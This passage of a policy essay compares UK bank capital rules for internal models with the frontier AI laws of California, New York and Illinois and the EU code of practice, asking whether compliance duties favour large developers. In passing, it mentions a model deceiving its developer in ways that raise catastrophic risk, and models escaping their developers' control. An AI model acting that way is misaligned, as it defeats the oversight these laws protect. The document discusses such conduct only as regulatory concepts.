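The lower standardised weight closes about 47% of the gap, four times as much as the 7% minimum would. Together they close 59%. Benetton and colleagues estimate that each percentage point of risk weight adds about one basis point to the mortgage rate. On that estimate, the two measures together would reduce the large bank's price advantage from about 32 basis points to 13.

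This change also gives small banks more reason to make safe loans. The PRA had told the CMA that the gap might be pushing standardised lenders towards riskier mortgages, where their disadvantage was smaller. Cutting the risk weight on the safest loans reduces that incentive, whereas an equal cut at every loan-to-value ratio would not. The change also helps building societies that have safe borrowers but can't use a model to show it.

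In the example, lowering the standardised risk weight to 20% leaves the bank with £1,950 less capital for each £100,000 loan. This is a drawback because its supervisor knows less about its risks, which is why APRA sets standardised weights conservatively. But even at 20%, the standardised bank has nearly three times as much capital as an IRB bank at 7% for a loan with the same LTV. Unless the IRB bank's borrowers were much safer, it is hard to see why 7% would be enough for that bank if 20% is too low for the standardised one.

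Not all smaller lenders were confident that the reforms would help. In 2016, when the Basel Committee was still drafting them, Secure Trust Bank told the CMA that the proposed standardised approach would dramatically worsen the position of banks that used it. More detailed risk weights can be lower for safe loans and higher for risky ones, so a lender that had specialised in risky loans to escape the old gap might gain little.

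### Simpler models for mid-sized lenders

Regulators can also make internal models easier to get. Secure Trust said that a new bank can't compete for low-LTV mortgages without a model, but can't build one without years of data on such loans. Buying data doesn't necessarily solve this. Santander told the CMA that it could have bought records to build a model for small-business loans, but the records wouldn't have reflected its own, less risky lending.

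In July 2025, the Prudential Regulation Authority (2025) published a discussion paper on a simpler version of the IRB approach for mortgages. It would extend the foundation version, in which regulators set the loss given default, from business loans to mortgages. Mid-sized lenders find this loss particularly hard to estimate because doing so requires records of repossessions and forced sales during a downturn.

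Suppose a mortgage has a PD of 0.5%, which rises to 6.7% in a slump. If a large bank's model estimates a loss of 10% of the debt after a default, the formula explained earlier gives a risk weight of about 8%. If the PRA fixed the loss at 15% for mid-sized lenders, their weight would be about 12%. The simpler model would therefore give them two thirds of the large bank's reduction from the standardised weight of 20%. The 15% is illustrative, but the PRA expects its fixed figures to produce higher weights overall than full models do.

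When the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) announced the paper, it said this would greatly reduce the modelling, time and staff needed to get permission. The PRA had been disappointed by its earlier attempt to help, in which it supplied reference figures for lenders with few repossessions of their own. Lenders told it the figures were too cautious to be useful.

The proposal would not help the smallest banks. The PRA thinks they are less likely to be able to build reliable models, and banks that join its separate, simpler regime for small domestic lenders can't use the IRB approach. The PRA also plans to exclude the largest banks, partly because a foundation approach for their mortgages would conflict with Basel 3.1.

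It is hard to decide whether mid-sized lenders that have already paid for full models should be allowed to switch to the simpler version. If only new applicants could use it, the existing lenders would have paid an expense that their rivals avoided. If both groups could use it, some lenders might abandon models that measure risk more accurately. The PRA was inclined to let both groups use the simpler version permanently.

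UK Finance (2025), the banking trade body, consulted banks and building societies for its response to the paper. It distinguished throughout between "incumbents", which already have IRB permission, and "aspirants", which don't. The distinction matters because a rule that helps aspirants catch up with the largest banks can also take away an advantage a mid-sized incumbent spent years acquiring.

Wider access also carries a safety risk. A bank using the foundation approach would still estimate its own probabilities of default (PDs), which Behn and colleagues found that German banks understated. The PRA is also considering easier methods for estimating PDs, including simpler ways to calculate long-run default rates. Easier methods would help lenders apply, but would make independent checks on the results more important.

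The lower standardised weights also reduce the reward for applying. If the gap in weights narrows from 30 percentage points to 13, the break-even mortgage book in the earlier example rises from £1.7 billion to about £4 billion. Simpler models would cost less, but some mid-sized lenders may reasonably decide the new standardised approach is good enough.

The idea had not advanced far by 2026, when Sam Woods, the head of the PRA, still described the paper as "exploratory thinking" in a letter to Baroness Noakes.

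### British rules in December 2026

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) published its final Basel 3.1 rules on 20 January 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027 (A&O Shearman, *UK PRA final policy on implementation of Basel 3.1 standards*, 2026). The simpler regime for small domestic lenders also begins on that date (Pithia, Parmar and Ebienang, *Basel 3.1 and SDDT regimes*). The rules for market-risk models start a year later (PRA, *PRA sets out adjustments to its market risk internal model approach*).

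In December 2026, a standardised bank must still use a 35% risk weight for a low-LTV mortgage. Nobody can yet measure how the new rules affect prices or market shares. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Implementation of Basel 3.1* (2026) argues that more accurate standardised weights and the output floor will both help competition. It also expects the gap between average standardised and IRB weights to narrow, but this is a forecast by the body that wrote the rules.

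The reforms also will not raise every large bank's capital requirement. Mok (2026) reports in *UK banks face divergent Basel 3.1 capital outcomes* that Barclays expects its risk-weighted assets to rise, while Lloyds expects to benefit. Lloyds is one of Britain's largest mortgage lenders, so reforms meant partly to level competition may leave one of the main incumbents better off.

Regulators are reducing some of the extra charges on large banks. Several of these banks told the CMA in 2016 that such charges largely or completely offset the advantage from their models. In November 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee backed a cut in the average capital requirement for large, mainly domestic banks from 13.6% to 13% of risk-weighted assets, according to Business Quarter's *Bank proposes lower capital requirements for lenders* (2026). The Bank's review had found that the existing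 rules were a greater burden on these banks than on those with more international business.

The committee also wants to lower the minimum leverage ratio from 3.25% to 3% and add a 0.25% buffer that it could release in a crisis. The Bank of England says the leverage ratio has become a tighter limit on British banks as their average risk weights have fallen. Changes to it could therefore matter more to some large lenders than changes to their risk-weighted requirement.

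The Bank estimates that its wider reforms could support another £175 billion of lending by major banks, though the banks could instead pay the freed capital to their shareholders. The cut in the risk-weighted requirement has only a minor effect on competition in mortgages. On a £100,000 mortgage with a 10% risk weight, it saves a large bank £60 of capital, while the new standardised weight saves a small bank £1,950 on a low-LTV loan. But only the large bank gets the £60 saving, which slightly widens a gap that the PRA has been trying to narrow.

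## Do frontier AI laws give large developers comparable relief?

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois give large developers nothing comparable to a bank's internal-model permission. A permission lowers a capital requirement that small banks must meet in full, whereas these laws add duties for large developers and exempt most small ones. An early draft of California's SB 813 came much closer, because it would have protected developers of certified models in lawsuits, but the version that became law in September 2026 offers far less.

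### Who owes what

Under California's SB 53, a company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Most companies can't afford to reach even the first threshold. If a specialised chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, reaching 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million. A "small" frontier developer can pay for a training run of that size but has revenue of $500 million or less, so it isn't much like a building society. A typical start-up has no duties under these laws because it trains much smaller models or buys access to someone else's.

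The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill's near-final text, lists the duties at each level. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, giving basic facts such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

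A large frontier developer must do all this and also publish and follow a safety framework. With each new model, it must summarise its risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. It normally has to send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from models its own staff use. It must also give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns.

Singer and Phillips-Robins describe incident reporting as a duty of large developers only, but according to the committee's analysis, it applies to every frontier developer. The difference probably matters little, because few events qualify. An incident must involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

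New York's RAISE Act has the same two thresholds and almost the same duties. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the act, gives frontier developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. It also puts a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank supervisor, in charge of implementing the act. Large developers must help pay for that oversight, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, while academic research is exempt.

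Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first of the three laws to make developers hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It sets the same $500 million threshold for large developers (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but large developers have until January 2028 to meet the framework and audit requirements (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

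| Who is covered | Main duties | Gain over smaller rivals |
|---|---|---|
| California, all frontier developers | Basic report on each new model; incident reports within 15 days | None |
| California, revenue above $500 million | The same, plus a safety framework, risk summaries and reports on internal use | None |
| New York, all frontier developers | Basic report on each new model; incident reports within 72 hours | None |
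| New York, revenue above $500 million | The same, plus a safety framework, risk summaries, reports on internal use and payments towards oversight | None |
| Illinois, all frontier developers | Incident reports | None |
| Illinois, revenue above $500 million | The same, plus a safety framework and, from 2028, a yearly independent audit | None |
| IRB banks, for comparison | Approved models, independent controls and yearly internal reviews | Lower risk weights |

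A few provisions do make compliance easier. In California and New York, a developer can put the required information in a system card, a document many developers already publish about a new model's tests and limits. Both states can also let developers follow an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state rule. These provisions save work for companies that already publish system cards or report to federal agencies, but small frontier developers can use them on the same terms as large ones.

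All three states also leave enforcement to the attorney general, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* explains, so private individuals can't sue a developer for breaking these laws. Large developers benefit more from this because they have more duties under the laws, but it doesn't give them an advantage over companies without those duties.

### What developers gained while the bills were changing

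Large developers did get relief from proposed burdens. Before SB 53 passed, its drafters dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes these changes as responses to opponents' concerns. The opponents included technology trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress, while Anthropic supported the bill.

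The same round of amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. A frontier developer with revenue of $300 million would have had the full set of duties under the earlier text but now has only the basic ones. The largest companies got no relief from this change, and more of their competitors now have lighter duties.

New York's amendments had a similar mix of effects. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the original act used computing power to decide who counted as a large developer, and that the amendments replaced this test with the $500 million revenue threshold. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. The new test lightens the duties of laboratories that spend heavily on training but have little revenue yet, even if they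 have raised billions from investors.

If industry lobbying shaped these amendments, it weakened the rules for nearly everyone they covered. That could be regulatory capture, depending on how the changes came about, but it isn't entrenchment.

The thresholds could still give the very largest developers an advantage over companies with revenue just above $500 million. A developer with revenue of $600 million owes the same kinds of report, framework and audit as one with revenue of $60 billion. If those duties have a large fixed cost, they will take a bigger share of the smaller company's revenue. But both companies are large, and neither would be getting relief.

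### Can a developer lighten its own duties?

SB 53 does allow one advantage similar to an IRB bank's. Each large developer writes its own framework, so it can reduce its compliance burden by promising less.

Suppose one developer promises to have outside experts test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and to delay release until it has fixed any serious problem. Another promises only to consider outside testing where appropriate. Both can comply fully with their own frameworks, but the second releases its models more quickly and cheaply. Similarly, in the earlier example of two banks with identical mortgages, the bank with the more optimistic estimates needed less capital.

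However, this is an advantage only over other large developers. A competitor with less than $500 million in revenue doesn't need a framework at all, so even the vaguest framework is an extra duty for a large developer. By contrast, large banks' low estimates gave them an advantage over both standardised banks and IRB banks that estimated more carefully.

Publication may discourage very weak promises, because customers, journalists and regulators can compare frameworks and read developers' reasons for changing them. New York's law also requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California's requires them only to describe how they approach it. Illinois's auditors will check compliance, which should catch developers that break their promises but may do less about those that promised little.

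### Dean Ball's proposal for private certification

A law could offer much more relief by protecting certified developers from lawsuits. Dean Ball, an American AI policy researcher, proposed this in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

The proposal concerns tort liability, the duty to compensate people for wrongful harm. If a criminal uses an AI model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital might sue the developer for failing to take reasonable care. A court would decide, after the attack, what reasonable care required. Ball worries that courts are poorly suited to working out technical standards for AI this way.

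He suggests that the government authorise private bodies to write safety standards and certify developers against them. Developers that chose to take part would get a safe harbour, meaning that victims couldn't sue them in tort when customers misused their models. A developer would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly or deceitfully, and the government could withdraw authorisation from a certifier that failed to do its job.

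This closely resembles an internal-model permission, because a company pays for an approved risk-management system and gets relief from a burden that its uncertified competitors still carry. Unlike an IRB bank, which uses its own estimates, the company is assessed against a standard set by the private body.

Whether small developers would benefit depends on the fixed cost, as it did for banks. Suppose a large developer has a 5% chance each year of losing a $1 billion misuse case. Its expected loss is $50 million a year, so a $5 million certificate that removed the whole risk would be well worth the price. A developer with 1% as many customers and the same risk per customer has an expected loss of $500,000 a year, so the same certificate would cost it ten times what it saves.

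The gap may be even wider. A small company can't pay a $1 billion judgment, and its owners can lose only what the company is worth. If that is $20 million, their expected loss is $10,000 a year. The certificate would mostly protect the owners from a risk that bankruptcy law already limits.

On the other hand, legal costs can ruin a small developer even if it wins the lawsuit, so a certificate that ended weak cases early could be worth a lot to it. A certificate could also help a little-known company persuade a bank or hospital to buy its product. These benefits would favour small developers only if certifiers charged them much less than large ones. The price therefore matters more than whether taking part is voluntary, as it also was under the IRB approach.

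### What SB 813 would have given certified developers

The early text of California's SB 813 closely resembled Ball's idea. The attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three years at a time to certify AI models and applications. To be designated, an organisation would have needed a plan for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models escaping their developers' control. The organisation could have withdrawn certification from models that no longer met its requirements.

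According to the legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the bill would have required courts to presume that a developer had taken reasonable care when its certified model injured someone or damaged property. The presumption would have been rebuttable, meaning the victim could still have won by proving otherwise.

Pillsbury, a law firm, describes the benefit in an early version as an affirmative defence, except in cases of intentional misconduct. That would protect developers more than a rebuttable presumption, because a developer could defeat the claim altogether by proving it was certified. Under a rebuttable presumption, certification gives the victim more to prove, but the court still has to decide whether the developer was careful.

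*California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, praised the bill's early version as a voluntary process that would reward cooperation and make the law more predictable. Predictability helps developers plan, but some of it would have come from making it harder for victims to win compensation. The benefit would have been fair to victims only if certified models were safer, and to small developers only if they could afford certification.

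The early version is therefore the best example of proposed relief in an American frontier AI bill. Legislators dropped the presumption when they rewrote the bill around independent verification organisations, a different kind of private body.

### What the signed version gives them

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The state will designate auditors with expertise in assessing AI risks, but it won't certify developers or their models. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a public notice that the state isn't endorsing any AI system. Developers don't have to hire one of these auditors or have an audit to do business in California.

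The law gives developers only one direct benefit, which applies in lawsuits claiming that a model caused harm. In such a case, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) calls the provision's exact meaning unclear but suggests that courts may count an audit in the developer's favour.

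The sentence probably adds little to what a developer could argue anyway. American courts already accept compliance with an industry's usual practice as evidence of reasonable care, though not as proof. The sentence neither makes the victim prove more nor limits the damages. It also refers to whether an audit took place, not to how well the developer did in it, so an audit could hurt a developer that ignored the problems its auditor found.

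The signed law only slightly resembles an internal-model permission, which affects how much capital a bank needs before any failure. A developer that pays for an audit may be somewhat better placed in court than one that doesn't, but both have the same legal duty to take care.

A small developer would have to pay an auditor to get even this benefit. The law doesn't set a minimum size, so any developer can take part, but it doesn't offer small ones a subsidy or a lower price. The designated auditors may charge "reasonable market rates", but their fees can't depend on the result. Those rates can't be estimated yet because there isn't a market. An executive order that Newsom signed on 18 September gives the state until May 2027 to publish the criteria for designating auditors.

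Large developers may get the benefit more cheaply than small ones. SB 813 requires the state to avoid duplicate work, where practicable, by accepting audits that a company has already had for similar purposes. From 2028, a developer with revenue above $500 million will need an audit in Illinois. If a California court accepts the same audit, the developer will pay almost nothing extra, while a small developer would have to pay for an audit just for the chance to use it in court.

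How much the clause helps developers depends on how the state reads it. Mondaq describes it as a significant saving for companies that have already paid for audits, though they would still need to check for gaps. But the clause appears among the rules for designating auditors, so it may be more useful to auditors applying for designation than to developers facing lawsuits.

The standards could also favour some developers over others. The state must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Large companies can more easily spare engineers for this, and they might steer the standards towards methods they already use. The law also requires the state to consult start-ups as appropriate. Nobody can know yet which companies will have more influence, but the membership of these groups would be better evidence of capture than the fact that a large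 developer liked the bill.

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them. The association objected to California creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI may expect to gain from future rules built on these laws, but the laws as signed give it almost no relief now.

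### AB 1405 and the auditors

From January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from selling or conducting audits that companies need for compliance with California AI law unless they register with the state and pay a fee. The summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) also lists independence rules, such as that an auditor can't accept a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company in which it has a financial interest that could impair its judgment.

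The summary doesn't mention any benefit for developers, large or small. Small developers can't do anything to get relief under AB 1405, so for them the law doesn't resemble an internal-model permission.

Licensed accountants and accounting firms in good standing do get some relief. They can skip certain reporting and independence requirements because the state accountancy board already regulates them. This is a sensible way to avoid duplicate rules, but it gives accounting firms a small advantage over specialist AI auditors. If the rules kept many specialists out, audits could become more expensive for all developers.

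MLex (2026) quotes Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, who expects these laws to lead to further auditing requirements. Newsom's executive order gave the state until 16 November 2026 to make recommendations on several stricter measures, including having auditors work on site at frontier companies and verify their safety frameworks, and requiring frontier models to have a "kill switch" verified by the government. These measures would add to frontier developers' duties, and would bring relief only if the state offered something in return, such as the legal presumption that legislators removed from SB 813.

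### The European code of practice

The European Union does offer a benefit to companies that accept a particular way of managing risk. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models and imposes extra duties for those with "systemic risk". It presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act has no revenue threshold, so the extra duties also apply to a small company that trains a large enough model.

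The Act leaves many of these duties general, and the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to meet them. A developer that signs and follows the code can use it to demonstrate compliance, while other developers must show that their own methods are adequate. The European Commission said that signatories would have less paperwork and more legal certainty, and that other companies might receive more requests for information. The Commission must also consider commitments under the code when it sets fines.

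The Commission also promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that hadn't yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. This relief was temporary and came from how the Commission enforced the law.

Like Basel II, the code gives companies a choice of methods. But AI developers get easier treatment for using the common code instead of their own methods, whereas banks get a lower requirement for using their own models instead of the regulator's figures. The contrast is imperfect because signatories with systemic-risk models still write their own safety frameworks under the code, though they don't get a lower legal standard for doing so.

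Getting the benefit is also much simpler, because a developer signs a form and doesn't need the Commission to approve its models or risk estimates first. It must then follow the code, which could be expensive for a small company with a systemic-risk model. The Act requires reporting commitments to reflect differences in companies' size and capacity. A developer whose models don't carry systemic risk needs to follow only the chapters on transparency and copyright, and the Act exempts some open models from certain duties.

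Size hasn't determined which companies signed the code. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, and so did much smaller European companies such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias, while Meta refused. In Britain, by contrast, a lender's size was the main factor in whether it used internal models. The small companies' signatures aren't strong evidence that the whole code is affordable, though, because most of them don't train models large enough for the safety chapter to apply.

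## Do reporting and audit duties keep smaller developers out?

The reporting and audit duties probably don't keep smaller developers out currently, because the expensive duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. It is too early to measure the duties' effect on competition. After the European Union's data-protection law, which had no such exemption, small technology firms lost more than large ones. The claim that AI laws keep smaller developers out therefore depends mostly on whether those developers remain exempt, both in law and in dealings with customers.

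### Sacks's charge and Clark's reply

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, the dispute seems to have come from Anthropic's support for SB 53, which Governor Newsom had just signed.

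Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that simple rules with thresholds that protect start-ups could benefit the whole industry. He compared SB 53's disclosures to the labels on food and medicine. He also said that Anthropic would have preferred a single federal standard, and that it backed the state law only because Congress had not acted.

Clark's point about thresholds is a good answer to the claim that SB 53 hurts start-ups, as long as the thresholds work. But a critic can make a stronger case than Sacks did. Anthropic already had a safety framework, so a law requiring one costs it little. A newcomer has to pay for a framework when it grows past the threshold, or earlier if its customers ask for one. Once a system of reporting and auditing exists, legislators can extend it to smaller companies. The largest developers can send lawyers and engineers to every hearing, so they will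 have the most influence over the details.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, makes a more general version of this argument. A few large companies gain a lot from a favourable rule, while its burdens are spread thinly across everyone else, so the large companies have more reason to organise and lobby. He concludes that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench established firms, and he would rather leave most AI harms to general law, such as lawsuits for compensation. This might not be easier for small developers, because lawsuits are expensive to defend. His argument is about a historical tendency, so it doesn't show whether SB 53 has this effect.

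### What the duties cost

As with banks' internal models, the basic worry is a largely fixed cost, here for a compliance team or an audit. Suppose an annual audit costs $2 million for any company that has trained a frontier model:

| Annual revenue | Audit as a share of revenue | Does Illinois require it? |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% | No |
| $100 million | 2% | No |
| $500 million | 0.4% | No |
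| $600 million | 0.33% | Yes |
| $60 billion | 0.003% | Yes |

The audit would cripple the smallest company, but that company doesn't need one. The companies that do would each pay less than 0.4% of revenue. The $60 billion developer's advantage over the $600 million one is only about a third of a percentage point of revenue.

Much of the "startup ecosystem" that Sacks said he was defending has no duties. New York's law, for example, does not cover companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

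The $2 million is only illustrative, because frontier AI audits don't yet have an established price. According to the website Tech Jacks Solutions, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body, argued against the Illinois timetable because no credible independent audit industry exists yet. The price will also depend on how much an auditor has to check. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions of these reviews, and lists the extra cost and the risk of leaking sensitive information among their drawbacks.

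The few published estimates for related rules are rough. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked leading chatbots to read the RAISE Act and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Rinehart was writing for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, and opposed the bill. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* used the same method on a Californian privacy rule that requires companies to assess risks, for which there was also an official estimate. The German figure below comes from Germany's Federal Statistical Office:

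| Rule | Who made the estimate | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, June 2025 version | Several chatbots | 1,070–2,810 hours | 280–1,600 hours |
| Californian privacy rule | Officials | 120 hours | 18–36 hours |
| Californian privacy rule | Claude and Grok | 400–580 hours | 150–240 hours |
| Californian privacy rule | ChatGPT | 90–250 hours | 40–150 hours |
| EU rules for high-risk AI systems | German statisticians | about $600,000 | about $100,000 |

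At $150 an hour, the RAISE estimate comes to between $160,000 and $420,000 in the first year, or less than 0.1% of $500 million. Rinehart describes the workload as roughly one full-time employee. Because the estimate is in hours, it may leave out an outside auditor's fee. But the version of the bill the chatbots read was more demanding than the final law. For example, it required regular third-party audits, which the final law doesn't.

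The chatbots' figures aren't evidence of what companies spend, so comparing them with official estimates can't show which are right. Rinehart takes the gap between the two as a sign that officials may be too optimistic, but ChatGPT's first-year range for the privacy rule includes the official figure. Rinehart's more modest conclusion, that the costs are uncertain, is easier to accept.

The German estimate comes from a more conventional source, but it concerns the EU AI Act's rules on uses of AI such as screening job applicants, not its rules on frontier models. A start-up with $10 million in revenue would spend 6% of it on compliance in the first year, which is a serious burden. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives no cost figure. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, it says only that assessing and reducing systemic risks "merits significant investment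 of time and resources".

Small frontier developers are the most likely to be seriously harmed by the American laws, because they must file the basic reports whatever their revenue. But even if such a company spent $420,000 on compliance, that would be 0.3% of the cost of the $140 million training run in the earlier example. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues more generally that a company that can afford enough computing power to cross a regulatory threshold can usually afford to comply with the regulation too.

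### When a developer outgrows the exemption

An exemption can discourage growth if the duties arrive all at once. Suppose the full set of duties costs a developer $3 million a year more than the basic set, and the developer keeps 20 cents of every extra dollar of revenue as profit. It then needs $15 million of extra revenue to cover the cost. A developer with revenue between $500 million and $515 million would earn more profit by stopping at the $500 million threshold.

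This range is too narrow to matter much in a fast-growing industry. A developer whose revenue doubles every year grows from $500 million to $515 million in about two weeks. If the duties cost $30 million a year, the range would extend to $650 million, which would take the same developer four and a half months to cross. It might delay some sales until January to stay exempt for another year, but it would be very unlikely to give up growth. A developer with stagnant revenue has more reason to stay below the threshold.

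The threshold also counts the revenue of affiliates. A carmaker with $50 billion in revenue would therefore have to meet the full duties as soon as it started training its first frontier model, even if it had never sold an AI product. It would be new to the market but could easily afford the audit. The rule also stops a large developer from avoiding the duties by moving its models to a small subsidiary. But a small laboratory loses its exemption if a large company takes control of it.

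Banks had the opposite incentive, because growing large enough for an internal-model permission brought a reward.

### Duties based on what the leaders already do

Anthropic says SB 53 requires little that established developers weren't already doing, which supports part of the accusation that such duties keep smaller developers out. If a newcomer needs a year to build the same tests, reports and internal controls, the law gives established developers a head start.

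The newcomer can, however, read those competitors' published frameworks before writing its own. This saves it from having to invent the method, though it still has to hire people and run the tests. Small banks didn't have this help because large banks kept their models and default data private.

The advantage could grow if regulators turn the leading companies' practices into detailed rules. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend starting with broad principles and making them more specific as regulators learn what works. They assume frontier developers are best placed to develop new safety practices, though they also assume developers' incentives differ from the public interest. Under this approach, the detailed rules would probably contain many practices that began at the leading companies. A rule might then require a test that suits those companies'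 models, even if a newcomer has a cheaper one that works as well.

Broad principles also disadvantage small companies, because each company has to work out what the principles require. Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers can cope with this uncertainty, and they accept that a regulator who rejects their assumptions might prefer more detailed rules. Their assumption about uncertainty is reasonable for a company with hundreds of lawyers but not for one with two, so their case for broad principles would be weaker if legislators extended the duties to smaller companies.

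European officials have openly acknowledged that industry helped write the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said, "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs" (IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*). Like the consultations on Basel II, this shows that companies had access to the drafting process, but not that large companies used it against small ones.

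### Customers who ask for the same paperwork

A legal exemption doesn't help a small developer if its customers insist on the documents anyway. Suppose a hospital is choosing between a large developer that has an independent audit and a small one that doesn't. If the hospital requires an audit from both, a small developer with $10 million in revenue must spend 20% of that revenue on one or lose the contract. Airia, which sells AI governance software and so has an interest in persuading exempt companies to prepare, predicts that the Illinois duties will reach them this way, through contracts and procurement.

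This would affect start-ups that train their own models much more than those that build on a large developer's model, which can hand over that developer's published report instead of producing the evidence themselves. Customers' demands could therefore push small companies towards renting models from large developers, even if the total number of start-ups doesn't change.

The best evidence that business customers react to regulation this way comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. Websites use outside vendors to sell advertising, host videos and count visitors, and these vendors often process personal data. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) recorded which vendors more than 27,000 websites used during 2018. They visited each site through a connection that appeared to be in France, so they saw how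 the site treated users protected by the law.

A week after the law took effect, the average site used 15% fewer vendors. Three quarters of this drop happened within two days of the deadline, so the law almost certainly caused it. Sites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, especially Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17%. The increase was the same whether or not sites asked their visitors for consent, which suggests that the sites' own choices caused it.

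Much of the effect disappeared within months. By the end of 2018, the number of vendors per site and overall market concentration had returned to their earlier levels. Concentration in advertising, which had risen by 25% at first, was still 6% above its earlier level. The later figures are harder to interpret because sites had been adding vendors for years and would probably have continued without the law. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have decided it was safe to use more vendors again.

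Customers of AI developers have less reason to react this way. Under the GDPR, a website could be fined for sharing data with the wrong vendor, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that sites may have preferred large vendors partly to limit this risk. The American frontier laws don't penalise a customer, such as a hospital, for buying from a developer that has no safety framework. The customer may still want an audit for its own reasons, as many customers asked software suppliers about security long before these laws. To find out how much the laws changed what customers require, a study would have to compare contracts from before and after they took effect.

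### What happened to small firms under the GDPR

The GDPR also shows how much entry a law can prevent when it applies to very small firms. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. More than a third of the available apps left the store when the law took effect, and the entry rate of new apps then fell by 47%.

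Many of the apps that left had few users. If an app earned €500 a year and needed €1,000 of legal work, removing it made sense. But among new apps, the number that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year of launch fell nearly as much as the total. Developers can't reliably tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a cost that discourages half of developers also prevents many future successes. If an AI law deterred new developers, the loss could be large for the same reason.

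Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The survey missed developers who had already left the market, so the true shares may be higher. The researchers estimate that in the long run the law would reduce the benefit to app users by 32%, not counting any benefit from better privacy.

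*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022) estimates that the GDPR reduced the profits of the firms exposed to it by 8% and their sales by 2%. Profits fell nearly twice as much at small technology companies, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected. Critics of AI laws would expect the same pattern if those laws treated companies of every size alike.

These results share a weakness. The GDPR applies to any company that handles Europeans' data, wherever it is based, so it is hard to find similar, unaffected companies for comparison. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, reviews this research and finds that most of it reports harm to firms. He also warns that some firms complied more fully than others, and that some regulators enforced the law more strictly.

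The GDPR is a poor guide to the size of any effect in frontier AI. It applied even to developers who worked alone, whereas SB 53 exempts nearly all small companies. The GDPR also raised costs and reduced revenue, the latter by restricting the use of personal data for advertising. Of the surveyed developers who relied on advertising, 38% reported lower revenue. SB 53 makes developers publish information about their models but doesn't stop them from selling access. The GDPR evidence is more useful as a warning about what could happen if legislators removed the exemptions for small companies.

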